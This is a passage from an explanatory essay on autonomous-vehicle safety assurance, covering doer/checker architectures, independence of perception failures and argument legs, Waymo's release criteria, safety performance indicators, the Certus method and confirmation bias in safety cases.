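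If the doer can send a message that overrides the checker, a faulty doer can send it too, so the checker no longer protects the car when the doer fails. The blog that carries *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* calls this the command override anti-pattern. Without the override, designers have to choose between a car that avoids narrow alleys and a more capable checker, which takes more work to verify.

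A doer can also accidentally prevent the checker from taking over. In one common design, the checker takes over only when the doer's self-test reports a fault or its heartbeat, a regular signal that its computer is running, stops. The designers assume that a failed doer will stop sending this signal, but a timer may keep sending it after much of the driving software has crashed. The car then follows whatever commands the broken software produces. A neural network that overlooks a pedestrian hasn't crashed, and it will pass a self-test because it is working as built.

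To find such mistakes, Koopman and colleagues suggest that engineers imagine a doer that knows every detail of the design and wants to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, they have to develop the doer to a high level of integrity too, which defeats a main purpose of having a checker. They may instead argue that such a failure is unlikely in practice, but only with strong evidence.

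A test car may have a big red button that lets the safety driver disengage the automation. If the button is only an input to the main driving computer, it may not work when the doer (the subsystem that drives the car) is malicious or has frozen. The button needs its own connection to a mechanism that makes the car safe.

### Why the checker may need learned perception

If the checker gets its list of objects from the doer, it cannot catch the doer's perception errors. When the doer's network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the checker's list, and the checker approves the command to drive on. Rules such as those of RSS can still catch bad planning in this setup.

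Giving the checker its own radar or lidar, which responds to solid objects without identifying them, can help a great deal. In March 2018 an autonomous test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Diemert (2026) recounts in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that the car's perception system detected an object several seconds before the crash but did not correctly classify it as a pedestrian or track her as she moved. A checker that braked for any solid object on a collision course might have saved her.

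However, such a checker might also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and it could not tell a lamp post from a person about to step off the kerb. It would have to slow down for both or wait until the person was in the road. To do better, it would need a learned component of its own to recognise people. SMIRK's second network was a learned checker, and it often vetoed correct detections of the construction worker.

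Two learned components can still be better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose the doer and the checker each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million pedestrians. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is hard for any sensor to detect, perhaps because of dark clothing and heavy rain, they will both miss the same pedestrian about a hundred times as often. Each component's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

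The blog page that carries *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) also warns against assuming that perception failures are independent. Engineers can measure how often two perception components miss the same pedestrian. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens for fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, they need a sample of about 30,000 pedestrians with no joint misses. They also need another way to find the pedestrians that neither component detected.

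Adding more doers and taking a vote creates a different problem, because there may be several safe responses to the same scene. If one doer steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their outputs would steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) wrote that traditional engineers would use diverse components and layers of defence to reduce the trust they place in any one component, but they did not know whether this was practical for machine learning. A checker can remove the need for much of the safety argument about planning, but the company still has to argue that perception is good enough.

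### Two arguments with one assumption

Suppose a company has two arguments that its car is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. But if half of each argument's doubt comes from the same assumption, there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is false and both arguments are unsound. Both could also be unsound for separate reasons, which brings the total to about 5.3 per cent.

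| Number of arguments | Chance that all are unsound, if independent | Chance if half of each one's doubt is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

After the second argument, more of the same achieve almost nothing. The company would do better to investigate the shared assumption.

Engineers have used such multi-legged arguments for years. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about its protection software, and a British defence standard called for one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistics. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) found no formal theory behind the practice and began to develop one.

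They separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions. Suppose that software passes 4,603 test demands without a failure. This supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence, provided that the tests represent real use. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure of that, the remaining doubt about doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. In general, if the evidence leaves doubt $\alpha$ and the assumption has probability $p$ of being false, the doubt about the claim is at most

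$$\alpha(1-p) + p$$

Longer testing reduces $\alpha$, but the total doubt cannot fall below $p$. A second leg helps because it replaces $p$ in the total with $r$, the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. With $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 10 per cent, a single leg leaves 19 per cent doubt. Two legs leave 10.9 per cent if $r$ is 1 per cent, and 14.5 per cent if $r$ is 5 per cent. If both legs rest on the same assumption, the doubt stays at 19 per cent. The calculation is conservative because it does not reduce the doubt further when both legs are valid.

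Argument legs of different kinds can do better. A proof covers every case if the specification is right, while tests can reveal that the specification is wrong. With the same 10 per cent figures, testing alone leaves 19 per cent doubt and a proof alone leaves 10 per cent. Together they leave 1.9 per cent if their assumptions are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both assumptions are false, the doubt rises to 5.5 per cent.

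Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions are usually independent. An assessor who discovers that the tests did not represent real use has reason to suspect that the team also misunderstood the specification. Even physicists, whose laboratories around the world check one another's work, were overconfident for more than a century about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light. The legs can also affect each other directly. One relevant failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults, leaving the company with only its test results.

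Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much combined confidence depends on the independence of the evidence. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are adequately diverse and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's method reduces the combined confidence to 89.5 per cent.

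That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which seems too harsh if only independence is in doubt, because the assessor could always ignore the analysis of the code and keep the 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby provide a more useful check, which is to recalculate with the arguments fully overlapping. Here that gives 95 per cent. If the decision to release the car would be different at 95 and 99.5 per cent, the company needs evidence of independence before relying on the higher figure.

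### What the five arguments have in common

Different people produce the five conventional arguments with different tools, but those people often start from the same two documents, a description of the ODD and a list of hazards. The arguments may therefore be less diverse than they look.

| Argument | What the ODD determines | What the list of hazards determines |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | How often each driving situation arises | Which safety goals the developers write |
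| Proven in use | Which past conditions count as similar | Which events count as dangerous failures |
| Field testing | Where and when the cars drive | Which events the testers look for |
| Simulation | Which scenarios the engineers generate | Which outcomes count as failures |
| Formal proof | What the model of the environment allows | Which properties the engineers prove |

Suppose a company excludes flooded roads from the ODD because it plans to withdraw its cars before heavy rain. The test fleet stays in the depot during storms, the simulator generates no standing water, and the proof assumes that the tyres grip. All five arguments may then support the claim that the car is safe, but none provides evidence that the company will withdraw the cars in time. The company could look for that evidence by checking how much warning forecasts gave before past storms.

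A missing hazard is harder to find because no document mentions it. Asking a separate team to draw up its own list helps, especially if its members have worked with other kinds of vehicle. If they have the same training as the first team and have read the same accident reports, they will probably leave out the same hazards.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo's top claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into those from the car's hardware and software architecture, those from its driving behaviour and those from the service around it, such as remote assistance. For each method of evaluation, the safety case then has to show that the criterion for passing is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the car meets it.

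If the company relies on a predicted crash rate, it would have to justify its human benchmark and show that its predictions are reliable. Separating these questions is useful because the argument is weak if either the car only has to beat a benchmark that includes drunk drivers or the simulator is wrong.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses when it reviews a release. Some cover engineering work such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and the verification of requirements. Others concern how the car drives:

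| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car does against a reference driver, such as a model of one who is attentive and unimpaired, in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collisions | Crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers and with earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
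| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and rates of selected violations |
| High severity | Performance in foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

The criteria cover some of one another's gaps. The collision avoidance tests don't cover conflicts that the car itself starts, but the predicted crash rate does. The other tests can reveal poor behaviour in one situation that a low overall crash rate might hide. Counting strandings prevents the company from making the car look safer by having it stop whenever it is unsure.

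Several of the criteria can rely on simulation, though. Waymo estimates crash rates partly by simulating how real near misses might have ended, and it can also use simulated driving to check compliance with road rules. If the simulator misrepresents how the car responds to other people, the results for several criteria could be too favourable at once.

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all these risks into a single number, so the final decision depends on expert judgement. Their paper also leaves out the targets the car must meet. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use, then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo (2025) says that no autonomous vehicle company had shared this much detail before. Outsiders can use the paper to check whether Waymo has overlooked a type of evidence, but without the targets they can't tell whether the car has to perform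 well to pass.

The process can miss important faults. In August 2025, a few months after the paper was published, Waymo released software that caused some cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's release criteria included compliance with road rules, but the fault was discovered only through monitoring on the road.

In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that the top claim, absence of unreasonable risk, means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall, just as "non-toxic" doesn't mean "edible". This is a fair warning about the legal minimum. Waymo's criteria go further in places, since they also count delays to other road users, but we can't tell how much further without the targets.

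### Releasing a car before the evidence is complete

Developers cannot settle every doubt before release because some events are so rare. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a company that has simulated 10 billion miles, using data from 100 million recorded miles, and has driven 10 million test miles without an incident. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are many such events, the fleet will soon meet some that its developers have never seen.

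The company can get the missing evidence only from large-scale operation, which it can't justify without that evidence. Under Koopman and Wagner's solution, the positive trust balance, the company tests as much as is practicable, follows rigorous engineering standards, commits to learning from operation, and maintains a strong and transparent safety culture. It may release the car with less confidence than a traditional approach would require, but in exchange it must meet stricter monitoring requirements.

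Suppose a company believes its car has an 80 per cent chance of being twice as safe as human drivers and a 20 per cent chance of being twice as dangerous. The expected risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8 times the human risk. Releasing the car saves lives on average, but the public is being asked to accept a one in five chance that it will cause more deaths than human drivers would until the company notices. A small pilot fleet limits that harm if the company can detect the problem before expanding the fleet.

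Koopman and Wagner want companies to investigate near misses and correct their causes, as aviation does, because waiting for deaths would take too long. Like Wagner and Carlan, they reject low initial quality goals. They add that companies must follow established practice for ordinary software even though good practice for machine learning is still developing.

The main tool for this monitoring is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a concept from UL 4600. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* defines it as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Ride smoothness is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. "Camera 1 misses 1 per cent of objects" is not an SPI either, because whether that rate is good enough depends on the other sensors. When an SPI crosses its threshold, its claim is false, and the company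 has to correct the safety case.

One event may not be enough to cross the threshold. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, a fleet exactly on target will have at least one in that distance about 63 per cent of the time. It will have four or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so four incidents are a good reason to reject the claim. Some indicators therefore make sense only for the whole fleet and cannot be used to decide when an individual car should stop.

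SPIs can test the assumptions that several arguments share. A company that excludes flooded roads from the ODD can count how often its cars encounter them in service. It can also count how often the doer and the checker miss the same pedestrian. Both counts would give a warning before anybody was hurt. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly describes monitoring as a way to reveal whether the car meets the metrics on which its approval was based.

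Monitoring that relies on the car's own records can miss incidents, because a car that fails to notice a pedestrian may not record a near miss either. The company also needs other sources, such as people who review recordings, public complaints and police reports.

### Updating confidence during operation

Diemert's dissertation at the University of Victoria develops Certus, a method for deciding how new data that arrive every day affect the whole safety case. Assessors express their belief in each claim in words, such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true". A formal language defines these words mathematically and specifies how belief in lower claims affects belief in the claims above them.

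Belief can also depend on an SPI. For example, assessors might state that they have very high belief that the car stops for school buses as long as the measured rate of violations stays below a threshold, and low belief otherwise. If the rate rises above the threshold, belief in the top claim may fall too. Before release, the company decides how much belief it requires for deployment and sets criteria for continued operation. Committing to these standards in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

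Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, while the managers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger trusted numerical estimates that understated the risk. Certus reduces the problem of ambiguous wording by defining its phrases, but it cannot ensure that an assessor's very high belief is justified.

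Diemert tested whether Certus behaves consistently, handles large arguments and can express different kinds of reasoning, and also applied it in a case study. These are sensible tests for a new method, but they do not measure whether systems with a higher rating have fewer accidents. Measuring that would take years of records from many systems.

### Confirmation bias and the search for counter-evidence

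People who have to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. This type of aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that those who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Diemert cites the crash as one in which confirmation bias is thought to have played a part.

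Favarò and colleagues (2023) cite a similar concern from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that safety cases are naturally prone to confirmation bias. They also acknowledge the belief that companies assemble safety cases afterwards from the favourable parts of an analysis. Combining several arguments does not solve this problem, because the same people may select the evidence for all five, and their optimism would then be another assumption the arguments share.

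Part of Waymo's answer is to publish its methods, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later. Its published crash record also allows outsiders to check some of the outcomes. But a company that publishes its criteria without the targets can still lower a target that a release has failed to meet without outsiders knowing.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from how people write and review the cases, which can change. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) treats countering confirmation bias as one of the two main problems in evaluating a case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the search for objections part of the method. Reviewers record defeaters, specific reasons a claim might be false, and developers must refute each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

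A reviewer of SMIRK could have written, "The training images show only three people, so the detector may miss anyone dressed differently." To refute this defeater, the developers would have had to test the detector on other people, and they might have discovered the problem with construction workers earlier. Defeaters work best when refuting them requires new evidence, because developers can refute almost any defeater if they only have to write a reply.

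Independent assessors are less attached to the system, but they can adopt the developers' view of it if they only read the developers' documents. Their independence is more useful when they can run their own tests. Ladkin and Littlewood's assessors, for example, needed a jammer to discover that a program depended on satellite navigation, which they had not learned from documents.
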